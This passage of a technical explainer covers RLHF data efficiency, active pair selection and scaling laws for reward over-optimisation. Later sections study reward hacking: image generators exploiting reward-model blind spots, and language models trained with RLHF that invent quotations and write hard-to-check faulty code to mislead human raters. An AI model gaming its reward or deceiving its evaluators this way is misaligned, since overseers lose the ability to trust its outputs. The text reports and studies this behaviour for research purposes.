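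Several methods try to solve this with an exploration bonus, which raises the predicted rating of unfamiliar outputs. Some of them train the reward model with a bonus for increasing the best achievable value of the penalised objective. Li and colleagues prove that this bonus has no effect with the usual KL penalty. The best achievable value is $\beta \log Z(x)$, which rises by one point if the reward model adds one point to every output's score. That shift changes neither the predicted comparisons nor the best generator. Li and colleagues' own bonus favours outputs that the reference model seldom produces, although some of these are rare because they are bad.

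Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate the bonus from the comparisons that raters have already made. They describe each pair by a vector $\psi$, the difference between the embeddings of its two outputs, and make the bonus proportional to

$$\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1} \psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s \psi_s^\top$$

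where the sum covers past comparisons, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps $V$ invertible. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and raters have compared 99 pairs that differ only in length, each with a vector of length 1. The square root is 0.1 for another such pair and 1 for a pair that differs only in tone, so the bonus steers the generator towards variations in tone. Both papers report better results than earlier online methods.

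### Which comparisons are informative

A reward model learns little from a comparison whose result it already predicts. If one summary of the beach post is clear and the other is about car insurance, every rater will choose the clear one. Comparing two nearly identical summaries is just as uninformative because the choice is arbitrary, as it is between two equally good photographs in preferential Bayesian optimisation.

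A reward model can be uncertain which of two outputs raters will prefer because it lacks data (*epistemic* uncertainty) or because raters choose inconsistently (*aleatoric* uncertainty). More labels reduce only epistemic uncertainty. A single reward model predicts 50% in both cases, so its predictions cannot show which pairs are worth labelling.

An *ensemble* can show the difference. It consists of several reward models, or several heads on one backbone, that all fit the existing labels but started from different random weights. The members agree where labels are plentiful and tend to differ elsewhere. The table gives three members' estimates of the chance that a rater prefers the first summary of a pair.

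| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average | Variance | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear summary and one about car insurance | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 0.003 bits |
| Two summaries with almost the same words | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 bits |
| One that mentions his nerves and one that mentions the bicycle | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 | 0.35 bits |

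The last column shows how much a label should reveal about which member is right. It is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the members' average uncertainty:

$$I = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3} h(p_k), \qquad h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The average prediction is 50% for both the nearly identical pair and the nerves-or-bicycle pair, but only the second is worth labelling. If the three members start out equally credible and a rater chooses the summary that mentions his nerves, their credibility changes to 60%, 33% and 7%. A label on the nearly identical pair would leave each member within one percentage point of a third.

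### Ten times fewer labels in a simulation

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind combined online collection with this way of choosing pairs. Their generator was Gemma 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters that had learned only by imitation. They trained it on 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and summarisation, with one comparison per prompt. They used another 1,000 prompts for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

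The researchers simulated all the human judgements with a reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human labels. The reward model scored the two responses, and the program chose between them at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model. The same simulator measured the win rate, the average probability of choosing the new generator's response over the original one's. The researchers compared four methods.

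| Method | Responses the simulated rater compares | When the models change |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two from the original generator | After all the labels are in |
| Periodic | Two from the latest generator | Every 25,600 labels, with retraining from the start |
| Online | A random two of 16 from the current generator | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | The pair, out of the 120 possible among 16 responses, on which the ensemble's predictions vary most | Every 64 labels |

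**The nudge.** To update the generator, the program increases or decreases the log-probability of response $y$, compared with response $y'$, in proportion to

$$p(y \succ y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

where $p$ is the reward model's predicted chance that a rater prefers $y$. It uses every pair in both orders. Without $\epsilon$, a predicted chance of 80% pushes one response up by 0.3 and the other down by 0.3. Earlier online methods of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. A lower learning rate or a return to an earlier version avoided the collapse but gave a lower win rate.

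A small positive $\epsilon$, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge, prevented the collapse without that loss. If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, the pushes in the example would be 0.35 up and 0.25 down. This probably helps because lowering a poor response's probability doesn't determine which other responses gain that probability. DPO has the same problem. The nudge keeps more of the probability on text the generator already writes. A penalty also keeps the generator near a moving average of its recent weights, rather than a fixed reference model.

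**The reward model.** The researchers also tried updating the generator directly from the choices, with no reward model. Their best version did better than offline training but fell well short of the online method, probably because a reward model lets each label inform training on many more outputs. For every 64 comparisons, the generator writes 16 responses to each of the 64 labelled prompts and to each of 64 new prompts without labels. The program trains the generator on the compared pairs and on pairs that the reward model scores far apart. The simulated rater has judged only a quarter of the pairs in each update. This method takes more computation, since the generator writes 32 responses per label.

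To choose pairs, the researchers added an ensemble of 100 heads to the reward model's backbone, which increased its size by less than 5%. Each head adds the outputs of two small networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained on the labels. With enough labels, the trained network learns to compensate for the random one, so the heads agree except where labels are scarce. A separate head provides the scores used to train the generator.

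In one example, the task was to classify a remark about getting water from vegetables as positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." Only the second pair can help the reward model learn the right answer, because its two responses disagree.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate of offline training with 200,000. Choosing which pairs to label improved on ordinary online training, but it accounts for only part of the tenfold reduction in labels, which also includes the effects of online collection, the nudge and the additional responses.

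The saving might be smaller with real raters. The simulator gives each response one fixed score and makes exactly the kind of random errors that the Bradley–Terry model assumes, but people differ in taste and their standards drift. The simulator also answers immediately. Collecting 20,000 human labels in batches of 64 would take more than 300 rounds, and training would have to wait for the slowest rater in each. At ten minutes per round, this would take over two days without a break.

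### The projected thousandfold saving

Asghari and colleagues expect their method to match a billion offline labels with one million of its own, a saving of 1,000 times. They get this figure by fitting a curve to the win rates of each method:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here $n$ is the number of labels, $a$ is the number at which the curve reaches 50%, and $b$ determines how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Let $m$ be the number of offline labels that gives the same win rate as $n$ labels with the new method. Setting the two curves equal gives

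$$m = a_{\text{off}}\left(\frac{n}{a_{\text{new}}}\right)^{k}, \qquad k = \frac{b_{\text{new}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

so the saving, $m/n$, grows in proportion to $n^{k-1}$. If both curves had the same exponent, the new method would save the same factor at every budget. If its exponent were twice as large, the saving would double whenever the number of labels doubled. A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at a million implies that $k - 1 = \log 100 / \log 50$, or about 1.18, so $k$ is about 2.2.

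| Labels with the new method | Equivalent offline labels | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 10 times |
| 200,000 | 30 million | 150 times |
| 1 million | 1 billion | 1,000 times |

The experiment ended at 200,000 labels, so only the first row is based on measurements of both methods. The last row extends the new method's curve by a factor of 5 and the offline curve by a factor of 5,000. Small errors in the exponents would change the result considerably. At a million labels, the saving would be 500-fold if $k$ were 2 and about 70-fold if $k$ were 1.5.

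The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%, which is unlikely for a generator of fixed size, especially since the simulated rater chooses at random and sometimes prefers the worse response. If the new method levelled off at 90%, extra labels would stop increasing the saving. If offline training levelled off at a lower win rate than the new method, no number of offline labels would match it and the saving would be infinite. The measured tenfold saving is more useful to developers, who would not buy a billion labels.

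### A cheaper uncertainty estimate

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* describes how to estimate epistemic uncertainty from one trained reward model instead of an ensemble. The method measures the curvature of the training loss, meaning how sharply the loss rises when the roughly 512 weights in the last layer change. A sharp rise means the labels determine those weights well, because other values would fit the labels much worse. The method then represents the plausible reward models with a Gaussian distribution whose covariance is the inverse of this curvature. This is the *Laplace approximation*, and restricting it to the last layer keeps the computation small.

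For each prompt, the program draws one reward model at random and takes its favourite response as the first of a pair, much as in preferential Bayesian optimisation. It then picks the second response by a weighted mixture of how good that response seems and how uncertain the result of the comparison would be. The researchers tested this on a 70-million-parameter language model, with another model as the rater. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model was 59.7% accurate with the best mixture and 56.1% with random pairs, averaged over three runs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, from a single run.

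These results are encouraging but noisy. Accuracy with random pairs was lower in the larger experiment, even though it used more labels. In that experiment, the best mixture gave all the weight to how good the rival seemed and none to the uncertainty of the result. Choosing the most uncertain rival gave 58.7%. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from comparing good responses with each other.

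### How many labels are enough

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, prove a guarantee for a simplified problem. The developer has a fixed collection of pairs of outputs, each pair described by a vector $z$, and the gap between the two outputs' hidden scores is $z^\top\theta^*$ for some unknown $\theta^*$. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, and no pair is tied. The developer wants to identify the better output in every pair, with probability at least $1 - \delta$.

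A pair is settled when the range of plausible gaps no longer includes zero. The labels it takes depend on how wide the range is compared with the gap, so the main term in the guarantee is

$$\rho^* = \min_\lambda \max_z \frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1} z}{(z^\top \theta^*)^2}$$

where $\lambda$ gives the share of labels for each pair and $H(\lambda)$ measures how much those labels reveal about $\theta^*$. The numerator is the squared uncertainty about a pair's gap, and the denominator is the squared gap. The minimum is the best plan for someone who already knows $\theta^*$. Zhao and Jun's algorithm approaches it without that knowledge, at the cost of logarithmic factors and a warm-up phase. At the end, it must also collect fresh answers for all the pairs it chose after the warm-up, because its error bound doesn't allow earlier answers to influence the choice of questions.

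They also prove a lower limit for any method. Up to logarithmic factors, $\rho^*$ is at most $1/(8\kappa)$ times the main term of this limit, where $\kappa = \sigma(B)(1 - \sigma(B))$ and $B$ is the largest gap. This factor is 1.2 when $B = 2$ and 19 when $B = 5$, so the guarantee is tightest when no comparison is very one-sided.

A simpler rule is to score each pair as half the width of its plausible range minus the size of its estimated gap, then have a human judge the pair with the highest score. Suppose the plausible gap runs from 1 to 5 for one pair and from −0.5 to 1 for another. Choosing by width alone would select the first pair, although its winner is already clear. Under the simpler rule, the first pair scores $2 - 3 = -1$ and the second scores $0.75 - 0.25 = 0.5$, so the human judges the second pair, whose winner is still uncertain.

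The simpler rule can need far fewer labels than a rule based only on width. Suppose there are $d$ unrelated pairs, one with a small gap $\epsilon$ and the rest with a gap of 1. The width-based rule divides the labels almost evenly and needs about $d/\epsilon^2$, while the simpler rule needs about $d + 1/\epsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\epsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

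But half of those 200 labels go to the one pair with a gap of 0.1, where a rater prefers the better output only 52.5% of the time. Someone improving a generator has little reason to settle such a pair, because the two outputs are almost equally good. Every misjudged pair counts equally in the guarantee. Zhao and Jun also leave open how a more accurate reward model affects the finished generator.

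They tested the simpler rule on real human comparisons from a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, training only a linear head on a frozen language model. Averaged over 50 runs, the rule produced a more accurate reward model than random choice and four other rules. When the reward models picked the best of eight responses to new prompts, the rule again did best on average, but some of its advantages were within the margin of error.

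### When random choice does as well

Other experiments found little or no benefit from choosing pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO with generators of up to 7 billion parameters. The active rule keeps the prompts on which the generator's responses are least predictable, then picks the pairs with the largest gap in DPO's implicit reward. The table shows how often a judge from OpenAI's GPT-5 family preferred the trained generator to the original, with equal numbers of labels for active and random selection.

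| Generator | Task | Judge | Random pairs | Active selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General instructions | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | Harmlessness | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

With smaller reward models as judges, neither rule was consistently better. Active selection prevented some Gemma-2B training runs on harmlessness from collapsing, but other runs with active selection collapsed on general instructions.

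Each round of active selection and training took 181 seconds, compared with 9 for random choice. Oh and colleagues consider this 20-fold increase hard to justify. The extra time matters a lot when the labels come from a cheap model. When human labels cost a dollar or more, saving a single label could cover the cost of three minutes on one graphics processor, but active selection usually saved no labels in these experiments.

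However, this active rule does not select pairs for epistemic uncertainty. A generator can write very varied responses to a prompt even when the reward model can predict exactly which ones people like, and a large implied gap means that the model is already confident about the result. An earlier test of choosing pairs by the same kind of gap had better results. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) reports win rates 1–6% better than with random choice, averaged over nine runs, with GPT-4 as the rater.

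*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for choosing pairs of responses to compare. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, the rule picked two, and another model judged them. The researchers used the resulting data to fine-tune a generator with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table shows how much each rule raised scores on standard tests above the starting scores of 0.506 for the original generator and 0.290 for the untrained reward model.

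| Rule | Gain for the generator | Gain for the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain result (InfoMax) | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| A large model's response against a small one's, with no labels (DeltaQwen) | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than random choice for the generator and about as well for the reward model. Choosing pairs with a large plausible gap worked much better for both. The generator did better with 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than with 60,000 random ones.

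Obvious pairs may teach a reward model little, but they can still help a generator trained with DPO, because DPO uses the two responses themselves as training examples. The generator learns to move towards the good response and away from the poor one, so it matters little whether the label was predictable. DeltaQwen is the clearest example. It assumes that the large model's response is better and uses no labels, yet it was the best rule for the generator, so its advantage cannot come from information that a rater supplied. The generator also learned from other models' responses, some of them probably better than its own, which online collection doesn't provide.

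*Efficient Exploration at Scale* gets both benefits by using different pairs for labelling and for training the generator. The rater compares responses on which the ensemble disagrees, while the generator also trains on responses that the reward model scores far apart. DPO has to use the same pair for both, which may explain why choosing uncertain pairs does not help it.

Ensembles may not help, even with a reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* reports that the original RLHF experiments chose comparisons by ensemble disagreement, and this made performance worse in some tasks. A developer who can make only one change should probably start with online collection, which is simpler. Choosing pairs by disagreement is a reasonable addition when labels are expensive and the project trains a reward model.

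### Choosing prompts and raters

Asghari and colleagues took their prompts in random order and suggest that future work choose them deliberately. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) argues that drawing prompts uniformly at random can waste labels. For example, if 99% of prompts are everyday questions and 1% ask for sonnets, raters will keep judging everyday questions long after the reward model has learned to score them, while its scores for sonnets are still unreliable.

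Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026), in *SPROUT*, choose prompts for image generators. Their training method compares pictures within each prompt, as GRPO does. If all the pictures for a prompt are equally good or equally bad, the comparison provides no direction for improvement, and the computation spent on them is wasted. SPROUT tries to avoid such prompts before generating any pictures, in four steps:

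1. After each training iteration, the program records the size of the gradient that each prompt's pictures produced. Training computes this gradient anyway.
2. A simple regression learns to predict this size from CLIP's embedding of the prompt, so it can also score prompts that the generator has never tried.
3. The program goes through the prompts in random order and accepts each with a probability that increases with its predicted gradient. No prompt has a zero chance, which keeps the selection varied.
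4. The generator makes pictures only for the accepted prompts and trains on them.

The regression matters because the generator tries at most 800 of the collection's 50,000 prompts during training, with 8 in each of 100 iterations. CGPO, an existing method, favours prompts whose earlier pictures received varied rewards, but it has no information about prompts that haven't been tried. It did only slightly better than choosing prompts at random, and the difference could be due to chance.

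When Hu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on GenEval's automatic score, SPROUT matched random selection's best score in 2.27 times fewer iterations. It also scored higher on two benchmarks not used in training and on four reward models, including PickScore and ImageReward. With more training (16 prompts per iteration, or 200 iterations), SPROUT was still ahead on GenEval on average, but the confidence interval for its lead included zero.

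SPROUT reduces the number of pictures needed, not the number of human labels, because a program gives the scores. If people rated the 24 pictures per prompt instead, the full run would need 19,200 ratings, and the same speed-up would reduce this to about 8,500. But noise in human ratings could distort the selection. When raters give different scores to equally good pictures, the training method treats the differences as real, and the gradient can be large even though there is nothing to learn. A version for human ratings would need to separate noise from real differences in quality, as an ensemble does for pairs.

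A developer can also choose who answers. A 2026 statistical review, which has the same title as Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes methods that choose the rater along with the question. By the earlier formula for noisy labels, a label from a rater who is right 90% of the time is worth nearly three times as much as one from a rater who is right 75% of the time, unless the more accurate rater's tastes differ from those of the people who will use the generator.

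## When predicted ratings rise and real quality falls

A reward model's predicted rating for an output is the rating people would give it plus an error. An optimiser that selects for high predicted ratings therefore finds both good outputs and outputs that the reward model overrates. *Over-optimisation* means raising the predicted rating past the point where real ratings stop improving. *Reward hacking* means earning a high predicted rating by exploiting the reward model's errors.

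Random errors only make the predicted gains too large. Suppose that real ratings have a standard deviation of 1 across a generator's outputs, and that the errors are independent of the ratings and just as spread out. The best of 16 outputs then has a predicted rating about 2.5 points above average, but only half of that gain is real. If ratings $H$ and errors $e$ both follow normal distributions, the real share of the gain is

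$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(H)}{\mathrm{Var}(H) + \mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

however hard the optimiser searches. As Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, point out, a higher predicted rating would still mean a higher real one, so errors of this kind cannot make quality fall.

Quality falls when the reward model's errors grow as outputs become less like the labelled ones. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers were always better in the labelled data, the reward model learns to score length highly, and the generator then writes answers far longer than any a rater saw. No labels cover such answers, so their scores depend on how the reward model extrapolates. Some scores will be much too high, and the optimiser will favour the answers that receive them.

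### Over-optimisation curves

Measuring this decline with people would take a huge number of labels, so Gao and colleagues simulated human labellers with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a language model against the smaller reward models and scored the results with the gold one.

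One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one a small reward model scored highest was a sponge, with 0.23 from the small model and 0.48 from the gold model. Of 100 answers, the one it scored highest described a tornado full of sharp debris, with 0.90 from the small model and −0.34 from the gold model. The gold score fluctuates on a single question, and here it recovered when the program drew 30,000 answers. Averaged over many questions, it rises smoothly and then falls as the number of answers grows.

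Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the original generator. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas in $d$ fit the gold score, with constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that depend on the reward model and the method. Each formula peaks where its derivative is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in gold score | $d(\alpha - \beta d)$ | $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ |
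| Distance $d$ at the peak | $\alpha/(2\beta)$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gain at the peak | $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-n peaks at $d = 2$, or 4 nats of divergence, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. Losing the whole gain would take about 24 million outputs per prompt, so best-of-n is hard to push into serious decline by accident. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each update starts from an already changed generator and the divergence keeps growing.

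Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then successfully predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the reward model's size, while $\beta$ shrank steadily as the model grew. If $\alpha/\beta$ is 2, making $\beta$ 10% smaller moves the peak 25% further out and raises it by 12%. A larger generator gained less from optimisation, but its peak came at almost the same divergence.

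More labels also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, while one pass over 8,000 different ones improved it substantially. Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of label count.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. A dataset of $M$ comparisons involves at most $2M$ outputs, and nothing is known about the rest. If real ratings follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, even a perfect choice among those outputs can only gain so much. For a divergence of at most $K$, they prove that

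$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all outputs that would suit a given prompt. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the labels from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2. So 500 times as many labels buy 37% more room for improvement.

The formula also gives a rule for how far to optimise. Divergence beyond about $\log(pM)$ cannot raise the limit, because there are too few labels to support it. Doubling the number of labels raises this threshold by only 0.69 nats, and having ten times as many raises it by 2.3.

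To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the simulated rater and varied $M$ from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, the best gold score achieved closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ ($R^2 = 0.992$). $\log M$ fitted almost as well ($R^2 = 0.990$), so the exact shape is uncertain, but growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ clearly did not fit. They tested best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers, but did not train a generator. The slow growth agrees with the small gains from extra votes in the Arena scaling test.

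Direct preference optimisation has the same problem, even though it uses no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao's reinforcement learning curve to this family of methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the divergence. Correcting the training objective for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

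### What image generators exploit

When an image generator exploits a reward model's errors, the effects are often visible. Training with HPSv3 produced excessive saturation, and training with DiT-Reward produced stray faces.

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared several rewards on Janus-Pro, a model that generates pictures as sequences of tokens. Optimising against HPSv2, a general preference model, produced vivid but unrealistic colours and pictures that matched the prompt less well. Optimising against an object detector, which checks that the requested things are present, produced plain scenes with the object in the middle. So did optimising against a vision-language model trained to judge whether a picture fits its prompt.

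Every reward also led to pictures with broken structure, such as warped tennis rackets, extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures in which only one had such a defect. HPSv2 scored the intact picture higher in 108 pairs (53%), which is close to chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, which is unsurprising, because a racket with a bent frame is still recognisable as a racket. ImageReward, the best existing reward, was right 68% of the time.

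Their remedy, ArtifactReward, prompts the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B to say whether a picture contains artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the score. A program improved the question's wording by showing a language model the misjudged pictures, requesting better instructions and keeping the most accurate version. This took only about 200 labelled pictures. ArtifactReward was right on 80% of the pairs, though this figure may be somewhat too high if the pairs resemble the pictures used to tune the question.

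The table shows scores out of 1 from GPT-4o for the larger Janus-Pro, with 7 billion parameters.

| Reward used in training | Realism | Realism with ArtifactReward added | Beauty | Beauty with ArtifactReward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 0.547 | – | 0.553 | – |
| HPSv2 | 0.475 | 0.661 | 0.653 | 0.582 |
| Object detector | 0.517 | 0.630 | 0.544 | 0.547 |
| Prompt-matching model | 0.580 | 0.636 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
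| HPSv2 and object detector | 0.570 | 0.647 | 0.676 | 0.588 |

Training on HPSv2 made the pictures prettier but less realistic. Adding the object detector prevented the loss of realism, but the oversaturated colours and structural defects remained. Combining two rewards can correct a defect only if at least one of them detects it, and neither of these could reliably detect a malformed limb. ArtifactReward could, and it improved realism in every case, though it usually made the pictures somewhat less pretty.

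The results are more encouraging for the smaller Janus-Pro, which has 1 billion parameters. Every reward raised its realism score from 0.355 to at least 0.410, despite the defects. A generator can exploit its reward and still improve, especially if it started out weak. All these scores come from a machine judge, which may miss defects that people would notice.

### The Arena training recipe

When Ban and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev on the Arena reward model alone, the predicted rating kept rising while the pictures soon stopped improving and then got worse. This happened even though the reward model was built from millions of votes, which might be expected to leave fewer errors to exploit. Pictures from the best of five checkpoints won only 50.7% of comparisons with the original generator's pictures. Training on PickScore alone did worse, at 46.1%. Pictures increasingly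 left out things specified in the prompt, even though those from the Arena-trained generator remained at least as attractive as before. With a single score, gains in beauty, which are easy to make on any prompt, can offset missing objects.

Ban and colleagues therefore added other rewards one at a time. The table shows the share of 1,000 comparisons that each version won against the original generator, as judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

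| Rewards used in training | With the Arena model | With PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 50.7% | 46.1% |
| Preference and a checklist of requested content | 58.9% | 57.7% |
| The same, plus a checklist of unwanted additions for every prompt | 60.5% | 52.0% |
| The same, but checking for additions only on strict prompts | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| The same, plus a reward for avoiding known exploits | 52.6% | 41.9% |
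| The same, but with a veto on known exploits instead of a reward | 63.5% | 57.1% |
| Average of the 64.2% and 63.5% versions (58.1% and 57.1% with PickScore) | 66.0% | 62.6% |

A checklist of requested content brought back the missing objects, but the generator also learned to make them too obvious. One prompt asked for children's toys that appeared only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea, and the generator added a solid wooden horse on the table. A second checklist penalises unwanted additions like this, but applying it to every prompt also removed harmless detail and could leave a flat white background. Ban and colleagues had a Gemini model sort the prompts into strict, neutral and open ones, and applied the second checklist only to the strict ones, about 31% of the total. When two of the paper's authors labelled 400 prompts themselves, they agreed with the model 89.5% of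 the time on whether a prompt was strict.

**Vetoes.** The researchers then examined 205 of the best version's failures and found two recurring exploits. The generator put garbled text in pictures that needed none, such as strings of letters on a napkin. It also drifted towards photographs, even when the prompt named the style of the children's illustrator Elsa Beskow. A machine judge can spot garbled text in a single picture. Excessive realism is a matter of degree, so the judge compares the new picture with the original generator's picture for the same prompt. These detectors apply only where the exploit would go against the prompt, since drifting towards photographs does no harm when the user wants one.

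Rewarding the generator for passing these checks made it much worse, presumably because it could earn points for being free of exploits without making a good picture. A veto avoids this. If $z$ is the preference reward, measured from the batch average, a picture that fails a check gets

$$\min(z, 0)$$

so a picture with a preference reward of 1.5 drops to 0, while one with −0.5 stays where it is. A picture that passes gains nothing. The generator has no reason to make an exploit, and no extra reward for avoiding one.

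Vetoes worked far better than additive rewards, but no better than leaving the detectors out (63.5% with vetoes, 64.2% without detectors). They mainly changed which comparisons the generator won, with more wins coming from clean lettering and matching the prompt, and fewer from composition.

**Weight averaging.** The version without vetoes clearly lost to the original on 204 prompts and the version with vetoes on 234, but only 92 prompts were in both groups. Ban and colleagues made use of this difference by averaging the changes that the two training runs had made to the generator's weights. The result beat both versions without further training. Averaging two checkpoints from a single run helped less with the Arena model and not at all with PickScore.

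Users of the Arena website compared the pictures without knowing which generator had made them. FLUX.2-dev scored 1,133 points before training, 1,190 after training with preference and checklists, and 1,202 after averaging. The total gain of 69 points means people should prefer the final version to the original about 60% of the time, which is good evidence for the recipe as a whole. The last step gained only 12 points, less than the margin of error of about 13 on the final score, so the vote isn't enough to tell whether vetoes and averaging helped.

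Every win rate in the table comes from a machine judge and a single training run. A second judge, GPT-5.4, matched Gemini on the main steps but reversed its order for the preference-only versions, giving 41.7% with the Arena model and 51.7% with PickScore. Every training run on a second generator, Ideogram-4, also included a reward for legible lettering. With the Arena model but no checklists, the trained version won 26.6% of comparisons with the original. With checklists it won 55.3%, and its human score was 1,224, compared with 1,204 for the original.

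### Misleading the rater instead of the reward model

The reward model misses garbled text on a napkin, but a person sees it at once. A more serious failure occurs when people give an output high ratings it doesn't deserve. The reward model then predicts the ratings correctly, and an ordinary human evaluation shows nothing wrong. The copying summarisers in the GPT-2 experiments were a mild case, because the copied sentences were easy to check and mostly accurate.

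Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the harmful version on two tasks with correct answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. The researchers trained the models with PPO, using reward models to score the answers and the two easiest tests to score the programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program, and earned more for judging correctly. The last two columns cover only problems that the models got wrong both before and after training.

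| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preference model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The answers and programs were hardly more correct than before training. The trained question-answering model invented quotations and statistics that people found convincing, and argued for wrong answers without contradicting itself. The programs became harder to read, so people relied on running a few tests of their own, which the faulty programs often passed. People made more mistakes judging the programs even though they spent slightly longer on them.

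Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The passages average about 5,000 tokens, but training had cut them to fewer than 500. In roughly 87% of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not receive the passage. Because the generator could not learn to answer correctly and the reward model could not check its answers, training could only make them sound more convincing. When they repeated the training, the generator chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers.

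They then reran the experiment with the general preference model, a newer language model that could read the full passages, written reasoning before each answer, and a reward model that also saw the passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study, and they tested only one of the three settings. For the programs, they found the code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not retrain the model.

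According to Chandna and colleagues, the original researchers regard the missing information as part of the design, because real judges also lack the time to check everything. This is a fair point about judges, but it doesn't explain why the generator should be unable to read the passage. The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary training misleads people, but still good evidence that people can be misled in this way, because the approvals in the table came from real people with money at stake. The risk is highest where a rater cannot check the answer and the generator has no easier way to raise its rating.

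### How far the remedies go

A KL penalty limits how far the generator can move into regions without labels, but it penalises good and bad changes equally. Gao and colleagues found that it raised the predicted rating at a given divergence without improving the gold score. It had the same effect as stopping training earlier, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Training on preference alone still went wrong when Ban and colleagues used a small KL penalty.

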